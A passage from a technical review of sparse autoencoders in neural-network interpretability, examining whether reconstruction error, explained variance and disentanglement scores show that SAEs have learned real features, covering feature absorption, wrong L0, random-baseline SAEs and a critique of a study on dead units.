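A lower error can even go with a higher loss. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared SAEs on a version of the model Gemma-2-2B from which they had removed half of the weights in its main layers. One SAE was trained on this smaller model. The other came from the original model, with a quarter of its own weights removed:

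| | Squared error | Explained variance | Loss when inserted (3.125 without) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the smaller model | 1.49 | 88.3% | 3.297 |
| Taken from the original model | 1.70 | 86.7% | 3.219 |

The SAE with the smaller error damaged the predictions almost twice as much as the other. The two SAEs may differ in how many units they use per token, which affects both measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

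Training experiments give clearer evidence. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, took SAEs trained on squared error and briefly fine-tuned them on squared error plus the KL divergence between the language model's predictions with and without the SAE. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and its loss without it. Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave practically the same loss but a much larger squared error, since many different activations can lead to the same predictions.

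Squared error is still a reasonable guide within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues kept the sparsity fixed and changed only the number of units, the added loss varied smoothly with the error. But at the same error, TopK SAEs added less loss than SAEs with other activation functions, so the relationship found for one design can't be used to judge another.

The inserted loss is also an average, so it gives little weight to rare events. If an SAE misses a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 1 nat, the average rises by only 0.0001 nats. An SAE could therefore miss a feature that is active only in text about a rare disease without a noticeable change in the score.

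The insertion test also doesn't help identify what each unit means. The language model receives only x̂, so changing the code without changing x̂ has no effect on the inserted loss. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE with a separate unit for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active unit at a time, and so pass the insertion test perfectly, but its units would have no useful structure.

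Real SAEs with similar losses can also have quite different units. Karvonen found that SAEs trained on the combined objective from the start had losses similar to those of the others but did notably worse on several tests of individual units. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on 5 million tokens and another on 500 million. The SAE trained on less data came close to the other on loss recovered, but only 2.2% of its units had a close match in the other SAE.

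## Does good reconstruction show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features?

Good reconstruction is stronger evidence for an SAE than for a VAE, because the sparsity rule excludes most of the remixes that leave a VAE's error unchanged. Researchers who take it as a sign of correct features rely, often without saying so, on an argument with three steps:

1. Each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, each with a positive strength.
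2. The SAE can also use only a few units for each input.
3. A unit that matches no real feature wastes one of these few places, so only a dictionary of the true features can reconstruct the activations well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate the first step with the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The first step is a working assumption, and they cite evidence that language models arrange some concepts in a circle, which doesn't fit that assumption. The second step is true by construction, but the third can fail even if the first two hold exactly.

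### Feature absorption

Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" is (0, 1). The word "short" always starts with S, so the language model produces (1, 0) for "Sam" and (1, 1) for "short", but never (0, 1) alone. Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active units on "Sam" | Active units on "short" | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
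| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first dictionary contains the true features, but a sparsity penalty favours the second because it needs fewer active units. For the prompt "Sam is short", *Looking for feature absorption automatically* counts three active units with the first dictionary and two with the second. The second dictionary's first unit appears to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short".

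Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call it feature absorption when a unit seems to track a general feature, but a more specific unit takes over that feature's direction on some inputs and fires instead. They prove that reconstruction stays perfect at any degree of absorption, δ. On "short", the general unit has the value 1 − δ, and the specific unit has the value 1 and the direction (δ, 1), so the first coordinate of the reconstruction is (1 − δ) + δ = 1. The unit values sum to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where absorption is complete.

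The proof lets the specific unit's direction grow longer as δ rises, which many SAEs don't allow. But even if every direction must have a length of 1, the specific unit needs a value of only √2 (about 1.41) on "short" at full absorption, which is less than the total of 2 that the true features need.

With TopK, the wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the right one. If k = 1, an SAE with the true features can use only one of them on "short", so its squared error is 1, while the absorbing dictionary has no error. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a small simulation without an L1 penalty. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest unit values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active units than others.

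Absorption is often partial. In another simulation, where the strength of the general feature varied, the general feature's unit could still fire weakly alongside the specific unit to correct the total. With both features present, the general unit's value was 0.22 when the general feature had a strength of 1, 0.12 at a strength of 0.9, and 0 at 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so the specific feature doesn't always have to occur with the general one for absorption to happen.

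The "short" example comes from a real SAE at layer 3 in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but unit 1085 does. The direction of a linear probe for "starts with S" (a simple classifier trained on the activations) has a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the direction of unit 6510 and only 0.12 with that of unit 1085. But unit 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

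When the model was asked for the word's first letter, switching off unit 1085 greatly reduced its preference for S. Switching the unit off had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the S component from its direction. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed S component, and that the unit's overlap with the probe was not a coincidence.

### How often absorption happens

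Chanin and colleagues measured how often absorption occurs by looking for tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly even though none of the SAE's main units for that letter fired. They counted a token as absorbed if one other unit was partly aligned with the probe and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several units together.

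The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more units and in SAEs with fewer active units per input (a lower L0). Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* reports an average rate of 3.2% in a replication on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 units at layer 12. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

These rates are low, but the exceptions are hard to find by looking at examples where a unit fires. Chanin and colleagues worry about a unit that appears to track deceptive behaviour but fails to fire in many deceptive cases. To discover the missed cases, a user would need labelled examples, which are scarce for most features of interest.

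The evidence beyond spelling is weaker. A newer version of the absorption measurement, which is standard in SAE benchmarking, uses each unit's contribution to the probe direction instead of its effect on the model's answer. Dvořák applied both versions to whether a token is capitalised. The newer one flagged 12% of candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction, while the original flagged none of 727 in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B. The larger model could do the capitalisation task with 91% accuracy, so inability doesn't explain why the original version flagged none of its tokens. These results show that an absorption rate depends on how the researcher defines absorption, though one property in one family of models can't establish which measurement is better.

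### The effect of a wrong L0

Absorption requires one feature to occur mostly or only with another. When an SAE has too few active units, ordinary correlation between features is enough to make it learn the wrong ones.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They occur together on 40% of inputs, each occurs alone on 10%, and neither occurs on the remaining 40%. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and the true features has a squared error of 1 whenever both are present, for an average of 0.4. Now replace the dictionary with (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The error is only 0.04 when both features are present and 0.36 when one is, so the average is

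0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.088

The wrong dictionary reduces the error by 78%, although both of its units now mix the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in training. They generated activations from five features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8. During training, the units for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, they acquired a negative component instead. By this logic, a unit for French poetry in an SAE trained on a language model might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

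In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they compared a trained SAE with the true dictionary at an L0 of 5. The squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the true dictionary. They also prove that, whenever L0 is below its true value, small changes away from the true dictionary lower the expected error. Training will therefore move away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

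This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. A method that always found the true features would lose this comparison at every L0 below the true L0.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed features, but many units were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every unit was affected at 5. SAEs that started with too high an L0 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started too low didn't fully recover.

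Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, because units that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few units also performed best around that L0, on over 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which suggests that their units mix features more than necessary.

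The estimate is better at ruling out a low L0 than at choosing an exact one. In one Gemma layer, the average was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, the SAE's directions showed signs that some units were firing too often and others too rarely. Results from first-letter detectors also suggest that no single value is correct. Chanin and colleagues found that the detectors' average F1 score peaked at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B, far below 200, and that the best value differed between letters.

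### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations with an average of 20 active features. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, matching the data, so a wrong L0 can't explain their results. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

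They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold and sets values below it to zero. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train the Matryoshka SAE to reconstruct the input several times, using more of its units each time, so that the first units learn general features.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input allows fewer alternative solutions.

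A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so one unit can account for 0.34², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 well-chosen units removed only a tenth of what remained, 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, would be left. A random dictionary could therefore explain nearly 90% of the variance if the encoder searched it carefully. An SAE's encoder does worse because it chooses its units in one step, but the third step of the argument is still weak in a space this small.

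In the second version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Sparse autoencoders that explain the same share of the variance can therefore differ fivefold in how many features they recover.

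The feature frequencies help explain the low recovery. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE that ignored the rarest 1,600 features would lose less than 1% of its explained variance. Missing a rare feature, like missing the small dot, adds little to the reconstruction error.

### How far the synthetic result generalises

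One objection is that the synthetic features fire independently, unlike features in language. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a more realistic test would only be harder, and they also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that has correlated features. Recovery here is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest unit, averaged over features:

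| Design | k | Explained variance | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues read this as confirming their finding, and it does show that a high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. But explained variance also ranks the SAEs by recovery almost perfectly on this dataset, with only two neighbouring rows out of order. It doesn't show how good any one SAE is, since explained variances of 0.897 and 0.891 go with recoveries of 0.64 and 0.49.

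A second objection is that 20 active features in 100 dimensions is unusually crowded. Random directions in that space overlap so much that, if an encoder only measured how far an activation points along each true feature, around 50 inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one. The same calculation for 160 active features out of 73,728 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B gives about ten inactive features. Crowding probably also explains why BatchTopK failed here but found every feature in the simulations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where 50 features were at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features language models have, so it is unclear which case they are closer to.

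### SAEs with random parts

Since language models have no list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the **frozen decoder** version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the **frozen encoder** version, the encoder's directions stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each unit. The SAE learns the thresholds and the dictionary.
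- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 units. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned real features, the restricted versions should do much worse.

For JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, explained variance was 0.85 with normal training, 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 with the frozen decoder and 0.60 with the frozen encoder. The soft-frozen versions also matched fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type. The results for BatchTopK at the same L0, averaged over three runs, were:

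| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, from the best one or five units. Random guessing would score 0.5.

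Causal editing tests whether changing some units can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the test replaces some of the unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

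In the interpretability test, one language model described each of 200 units based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the unit. The second model's accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of units scored above 0.7.

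Dead units, which fired on less than one input in a million, made up 0.1% of units with full training, 0.5% with the frozen decoder and 1% with the frozen encoder. Counting them would have done little to reveal that half of an SAE was random. The paper gives no figure for the soft-frozen decoder.

### Do the random versions really match?

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). There appears to be no published reply, but the results give several reasons to think "match" is too strong.

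Of these three figures, the probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. Across all the models and layers, with three runs of each version, full training scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-unit probing accuracy in 21 and on editing in 20. Three runs can detect only fairly large differences, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal.

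Some of the scores also depend on parts of the baselines that are not random. Probing and interpretability depend on when units fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is trained normally in both versions with a restricted decoder. A good probing score for the frozen decoder is therefore weak evidence about whether the test can detect a lack of learning. The frozen encoder is the right baseline for these two scores, and it did noticeably worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE, and most of its units scored no higher than 0.7 on interpretability.

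Even so, an accuracy of 0.64 is uncomfortably high for units with random encoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 units to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. SAEs can also get high interpretability scores when there is little to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for SAEs trained on language models with random weights and SAEs trained on ordinary trained models.

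On the causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it fails completely on the target but leaves every other fact alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is 0.05 above that baseline, while the trained SAE's score is 0.22 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53. The test barely worked for any SAE in those layers, so the frozen versions' similar scores are almost meaningless.

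The strongest result therefore comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which nearly matches a normally trained sparse autoencoder on explained variance, interpretability and causal editing. How to interpret this result depends on how much a decoder direction can learn while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen autoencoder can learn very little. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out an exact match, but a unit can be useful without one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen unit can become strongly aligned with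 a feature it was initially unrelated to.

For comparison, the "starts with S" unit in Gemma Scope, which came from ordinary training, had a cosine similarity of only 0.52 with the probe for that feature. A probe only estimates the true direction, but a soft-frozen unit could evidently be as well aligned as units that researchers already accept as interpretable.

Tighter limits on movement help to separate what the starting directions provide from what the SAE learns. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, one-unit probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. They emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fell. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its start can still have a cosine of 0.31 with a new feature. With the same kind of random start and no movement, explained variance was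 0.43 and causal editing 0.56. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first small movement, as one would expect if an SAE can learn a lot through small movements.

In one run of a normal JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs mainly learn to select from a nearly random dictionary. However, the directions' movement was measured only over the first tenth of training, and they may have moved much further in the rest.

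They also compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones once, on the image model CLIP. They looked at images that activated rarely used units in four layers. In two of the layers, some trained units represented clearer concepts than the untrained units did, but many trained units in the other two were ambiguous. They judged clarity by eye and did not count how many units were clear.

For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap on each score separately. This is a sensible minimum if researchers compare each score with a baseline that randomises the part of the SAE that the score depends on. A frozen encoder is informative for probing and interpretability scores. For reconstruction, a frozen decoder shows how much variance an SAE can explain without learning any directions,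 which was more than half in these experiments.

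## Can both scores hold steady while most units go silent?

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) trained a VAE and an SAE together on synthetic images and cut the number of active SAE units to a tenth. They report that up to 90.6% of the SAE's units went silent while the mutual information gap and reconstruction error hardly changed. They conclude that sparsification inherently destroys interpretable units and that neither score reveals the damage.

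Roy and colleagues computed both scores in one part of the model and counted silent units in another, so their result is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. If they had used the same part for both, the evidence would be unusually direct, because they tested both scores in the same model.

### The experiment

The VAE has an ordinary convolutional encoder and a ten-unit code. Roy and colleagues attached one SAE with 8,192 units to a convolutional layer of 4,096 activations, and a second SAE with 20 units to the VAE's code. A limit of 50 active units can't constrain an SAE that has only 20, so the results concern the larger SAE.

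Training had three stages:

1. The VAE trained alone for 30 epochs (passes through the data), while β rose from 0.1 to 1.
2. The SAEs trained alone for 10 epochs with k = 500.
3. Everything trained together for 50 epochs, while k fell from 500 to 50.

In a second version, an L1 penalty replaced the top-k limit in stage 3, and its weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Roy and colleagues ran both versions on dSprites and Shapes3D with three random seeds each. They called a unit dead if it fired on fewer than 0.1% of the evaluation images, and "highly specialized" if its mutual information with at least one factor exceeded 0.5. At the end of stage 3 they found:

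| Dataset and method | MIG | Specialised units | Dead units | Image error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites, top-k | 0.142 ± 0.038 | 1,188 ± 42 | 34.4 ± 0.9% | 0.017 |
| dSprites, L1 | 0.226 ± 0.248 | 479 ± 59 | 41.7 ± 4.4% | 0.017 |
| Shapes3D, top-k | 0.183 ± 0.094 | 328 ± 42 | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 0.039 |
| Shapes3D, L1 | 0.167 ± 0.072 | 86 ± 16 | 90.6 ± 0.5% | 0.040 |

At k = 500, only 1.2% of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D, so the share of dead units rose steeply under top-k. Shapes3D was the only dataset on which most units were dead.

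Roy and colleagues trained the top-k models for another 100 epochs at k = 50 to see whether silent units would become active again. The share of silent units went from 34.4% to 34.7% on dSprites and from 62.7% to 59.8% on Shapes3D, which is good evidence that silent units stay silent under this training recipe. Over the same period, the number of specialised units fell by 54% on dSprites and rose by 82% on Shapes3D, so it doesn't track the share of silent units.

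They also varied the thresholds. Raising the death threshold from 0.05% to 1% increased the dead share from 33.7% to 47.6% on dSprites and from 59.0% to 68.8% on Shapes3D. Raising the specialisation threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the number of specialised units from 2,536 to 4 on dSprites and from 1,313 to 50 on Shapes3D. The dead share is fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but the number of specialised units depends heavily on it.

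### Scores from a different part of the model

MIG measures the VAE's ten units, and the image error measures its decoder's output. The dead units are in the SAE attached to the convolutional layer. The SAE could be connected to the VAE in two ways, and how much the scores should change when SAE units die depends on which one is used.

The SAE may be a side branch that reads the convolutional activations while the VAE uses the original activations. In that case, deleting all 8,192 SAE units from the trained model would not change MIG or the image error. Alternatively, the VAE may use the SAE's reconstruction of those activations. Deleting the units would then ruin both scores, so stable scores would be informative.

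Roy and colleagues don't make clear which arrangement they used. They describe attaching the SAEs "to probe interpretability", which suggests a side branch, but they also argue that the surviving units are sufficient to reconstruct the inputs, which follows only if the image passes through the SAE. They don't give the loss function for the joint stage either. With a side branch, the SAE could influence the scores only indirectly, by pushing the shared encoder towards activations that are easier for it to rebuild.

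Deliberate damage can test a score only if it affects what the score measures. Unless the image passes through the SAE, a stable MIG in this test is weak evidence that MIG fails to detect damage.

The natural reconstruction error for this test is the SAE's own error on the convolutional activations, which Roy and colleagues don't report. In SAEs for language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without countermeasures, and that this made the squared reconstruction error substantially worse.

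### How stable the scores were

The MIG averages were low throughout, from 0.14 to 0.23, so the models had little disentanglement to lose. In Chen and colleagues' dSprites plots, models with a MIG of 0.2 were still entangled. The scores here are ordinary, although Roy and colleagues at one point call them high. The VAEs in *From Core to Detail* (2026) averaged between 0.06 and 0.26 on dSprites and between 0.13 and 0.35 on Shapes3D.

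Even the level of the MIG score is uncertain. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, reports an average MIG of 0.005 for a plain VAE on dSprites and 0.118 for a β-VAE with β = 4. The VAE in the 2026 experiment ends its first stage at β = 1, as in a plain VAE, yet its average MIG of 0.142 is 28 times the earlier figure for a plain VAE. Differences in training or in how the researchers calculated MIG presumably explain this.

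The spread between runs is a bigger problem. For L1 on dSprites, the standard deviation of 0.248 is larger than the average of 0.226. Three runs with MIGs of 0.51, 0.08 and 0.08 would give roughly these figures. One of those models would be about as disentangled as the best that Chen and colleagues trained and the other two would be heavily entangled, so we can't conclude from the average that MIG held steady.

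For top-k on Shapes3D, a standard deviation of 0.094 over three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.23 around the average MIG of 0.183. Following each run from k = 500 to k = 50 could be more precise, but Roy and colleagues give no MIG values for k = 500. They report no statistically significant catastrophic change, but a test on three runs would probably miss all but a very large change. They also describe the MIG on Shapes3D as gradually decreasing, which isn't the same as stable.

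The evidence on image error has a similar gap, because the dSprites figures, 0.0163 to 0.0171, are the range across seeds at k = 50 and don't include a comparison with k = 500. The error is also fairly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.017 is equivalent to about 70 completely wrong pixels per image, slightly more than the error from drawing a 16 by 16 square two pixels out of place. Reconstructions this rough could lose some fine detail without noticeably changing the average error.

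### Problems with the counts

With 50 of 8,192 units active on each image, the average unit fires on 0.61% of images. If every unit fired equally often, all of them would count as dead under the loosest threshold, 1% of images.

The default threshold of 0.1% is more reasonable, but it rises relative to the average firing rate as k falls during training. It is about a sixtieth of the average at k = 500 and about a sixth at k = 50. A unit that fires on 0.5% of images at k = 500 and keeps the same share of the total activity will fire on 0.05% at k = 50 and count as dead. This effect could explain some of the reported deaths, but probably not most of them. Halving the threshold to 0.05% hardly changed the dead share, so most of the dead units evidently fire even less often than that.

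The definition of a specialised unit is harder to defend, because a unit that rarely fires can't carry much information. For example, an on-off unit that perfectly detects one of the ten floor hues in Shapes3D fires on 10% of images and has 0.47 bits of information about floor hue, so it misses the threshold of 0.5 even though it is as specialised as a unit can be. The definition can also admit a unit that mixes several factors, because it doesn't require low information about the other factors.

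This also casts doubt on the 1,188 specialised units on dSprites. Orientation has the most values of any dSprites factor, so a unit can carry 0.5 bits about it while firing less often than it would need to for any other factor. Even if the unit's strength reveals the exact orientation whenever it fires, it must fire on at least about 7.5% of images. Because 50 units are active per image, the firing rates add up to 50, so at most about 670 units can fire that often. A count of 1,188 is therefore impossible at k = 50 if the mutual informations are accurate and describe the units after the top-k step. The limit is even lower if the mutual informations are in nats.

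Roy and colleagues report this number inconsistently. Their main table lists 1,188 as the count for dSprites at k = 50. Another table lists it as the count at k = 500 and gives 328 ± 42 at k = 50, identical to the figure for Shapes3D. The extra training supports the main table, since a 54% fall from 1,188 gives roughly the 555 specialised units they report in the threshold checks. But if 1,188 is the count at k = 50, they give no count for dSprites at k = 500, and so no measured loss of specialised units as k fell. On Shapes3D, they report a fall from 905 to 328.

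Their sparsity figures don't match either. They report 90.0% sparsity for top-k and 99.5–99.6% for L1, and attribute the higher death rate under L1 to this difference. But the 90% is the cut from 500 active units to 50. With 50 of 8,192 units active, 99.4% are inactive. The L1 figures correspond to between 33 and 41 active units, so the two methods were almost equally sparse. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain why 62.7% of units died on Shapes3D under top-k and 90.6% under L1, so the training method must matter a great deal.

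Gradually increasing the penalty also can't explain the largest death rate in the study. On Shapes3D, about 90% of the units were dead from the start of the L1 training curve, when the penalty weight was 0.001, a tenth of the weight that the SAEs had trained with in stage 2.

### Whether the limit is fundamental

Roy and colleagues call the collapse intrinsic to sparsification because it occurred with both top-k and L1, persisted through extra training and appeared at every threshold. But all the runs used the same architecture and the same weak countermeasures. One countermeasure restarts units that have been silent for more than five epochs, but only when over half of all units are dead, and the reported dSprites rates never get that high.

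The other multiplies each unit's bias by exp(−0.01 × firings/t), which leaves silent units with a larger bias than active ones. If firings/t is a firing rate, this factor lies between 0.99 and 1, which is too narrow a range to revive many units. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that better revival methods changed their death rates from those they first reported. The rates therefore depend on the training recipe, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit.

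Other researchers have kept nearly all units alive at similar sparsity. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts with 64 of 9,216 units active at a time, or 0.69%, compared with 0.61% in the VAE experiment. Without countermeasures, 29.4% of the units were dead. An auxiliary loss, which trains dead units to reconstruct what the live ones leave out, reduced this to 0.4%. They count a unit as alive if it fires even once anywhere in the training data, which is a more lenient test than the VAE experiment's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the reduction at fixed sparsity shows that sparsity alone doesn't determine the death rate.

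The activations can also cause units to die. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead units on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3 with the same SAE settings. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A unit that starts with a weight of −0.01 on the first activation receives −10 from it on every input, and the others can hardly ever raise the total above zero. Subtracting the average activation before training removes this offset, and on AlphaFold3 it reduced the share of dead units at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

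Roy and colleagues' SAE formula doesn't subtract an average. Convolutional activations are usually non-negative, so their averages may be well above zero. This offset plausibly contributes to the dead units, but it can't fully explain them. Few units were dead under top-k at k = 500, and Simon and colleagues calculate that an offset alone silences at most about half of the units in an SAE without a top-k limit, well short of 90%.

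Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that low L0 makes units more likely to die. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dead units became more common in two SAE designs at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. A different auxiliary loss reduced the number in one of the designs, and the "dead" units still fired occasionally. The number of dead units therefore depends on the design as well as on sparsity.

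### Whether silent units mean lost information

A dead unit is a loss to the representation only if no live unit encodes what it would have encoded. An SAE could represent every factor value in dSprites with 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 units, one for each shape, scale, orientation and position on either axis. Shapes3D would need only 57. In a dictionary of 8,192 units, more than 98% would then be dead in both cases, but a person could still read every factor from the live ones. A high death rate is therefore compatible with perfectly interpretable units, although an SAE with so few live units might reconstruct the convolutional activations poorly, because these depend on combinations of factors.

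Roy and colleagues didn't measure how well the live units predict the factors, so they can't tell whether the dead units reflect lost information or spare capacity. In the medical SAEs, reviving the dead units didn't help. When Bouchacourt and Brison used the SAE codes to search for relevant documents, the codes with few dead units did about as well as the others in most comparisons and worse in three. A search score may miss some kinds of information, but these results don't suggest that the dead units were a serious loss.

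The same calculation weakens their claim that more complex data causes more units to die. They base this on two datasets, and consider Shapes3D more complex because it has colour and six factors instead of five. But a Shapes3D image has only 18.9 bits of information about its factors, compared with 19.5 for dSprites, and Shapes3D has about half as many factor values. More units may die on Shapes3D because a model can encode its factors with fewer of them.

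Roy and colleagues predict that real-world data will make the collapse worse, but they ran no experiments on large models. The best-known case is evidence against their prediction. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-unit SAE on GPT-4 with suitable initialisation and an auxiliary loss, and only 7% of its units were dead.

A reader could not have told from the reported MIG and image error alone that thousands of SAE units had gone silent. Researchers who care about an SAE's units therefore need to measure the SAE directly, regardless of how the surrounding model scores.

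### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would start with a VAE that has a MIG of about 0.5 on dSprites, so that the score has room to fall, and freeze it. Any later change in the scores would then come from the SAE. The test could continue as follows:

1. Train SAEs on the convolutional layer at several values of k from 500 down to 50. At each value, use two recipes, the original one and one that subtracts the average activation and adds an auxiliary loss.
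2. Replace the convolutional activations with each SAE's reconstruction, and compute MIG and the image error from what the rest of the VAE produces.
3. Measure the SAE's own reconstruction error, and how accurately a flexible predictor can recover each factor from the live units.
4. Count a unit as dead if it fires at less than a fixed fraction of the average rate, such as a hundredth, so that the threshold falls along with k.

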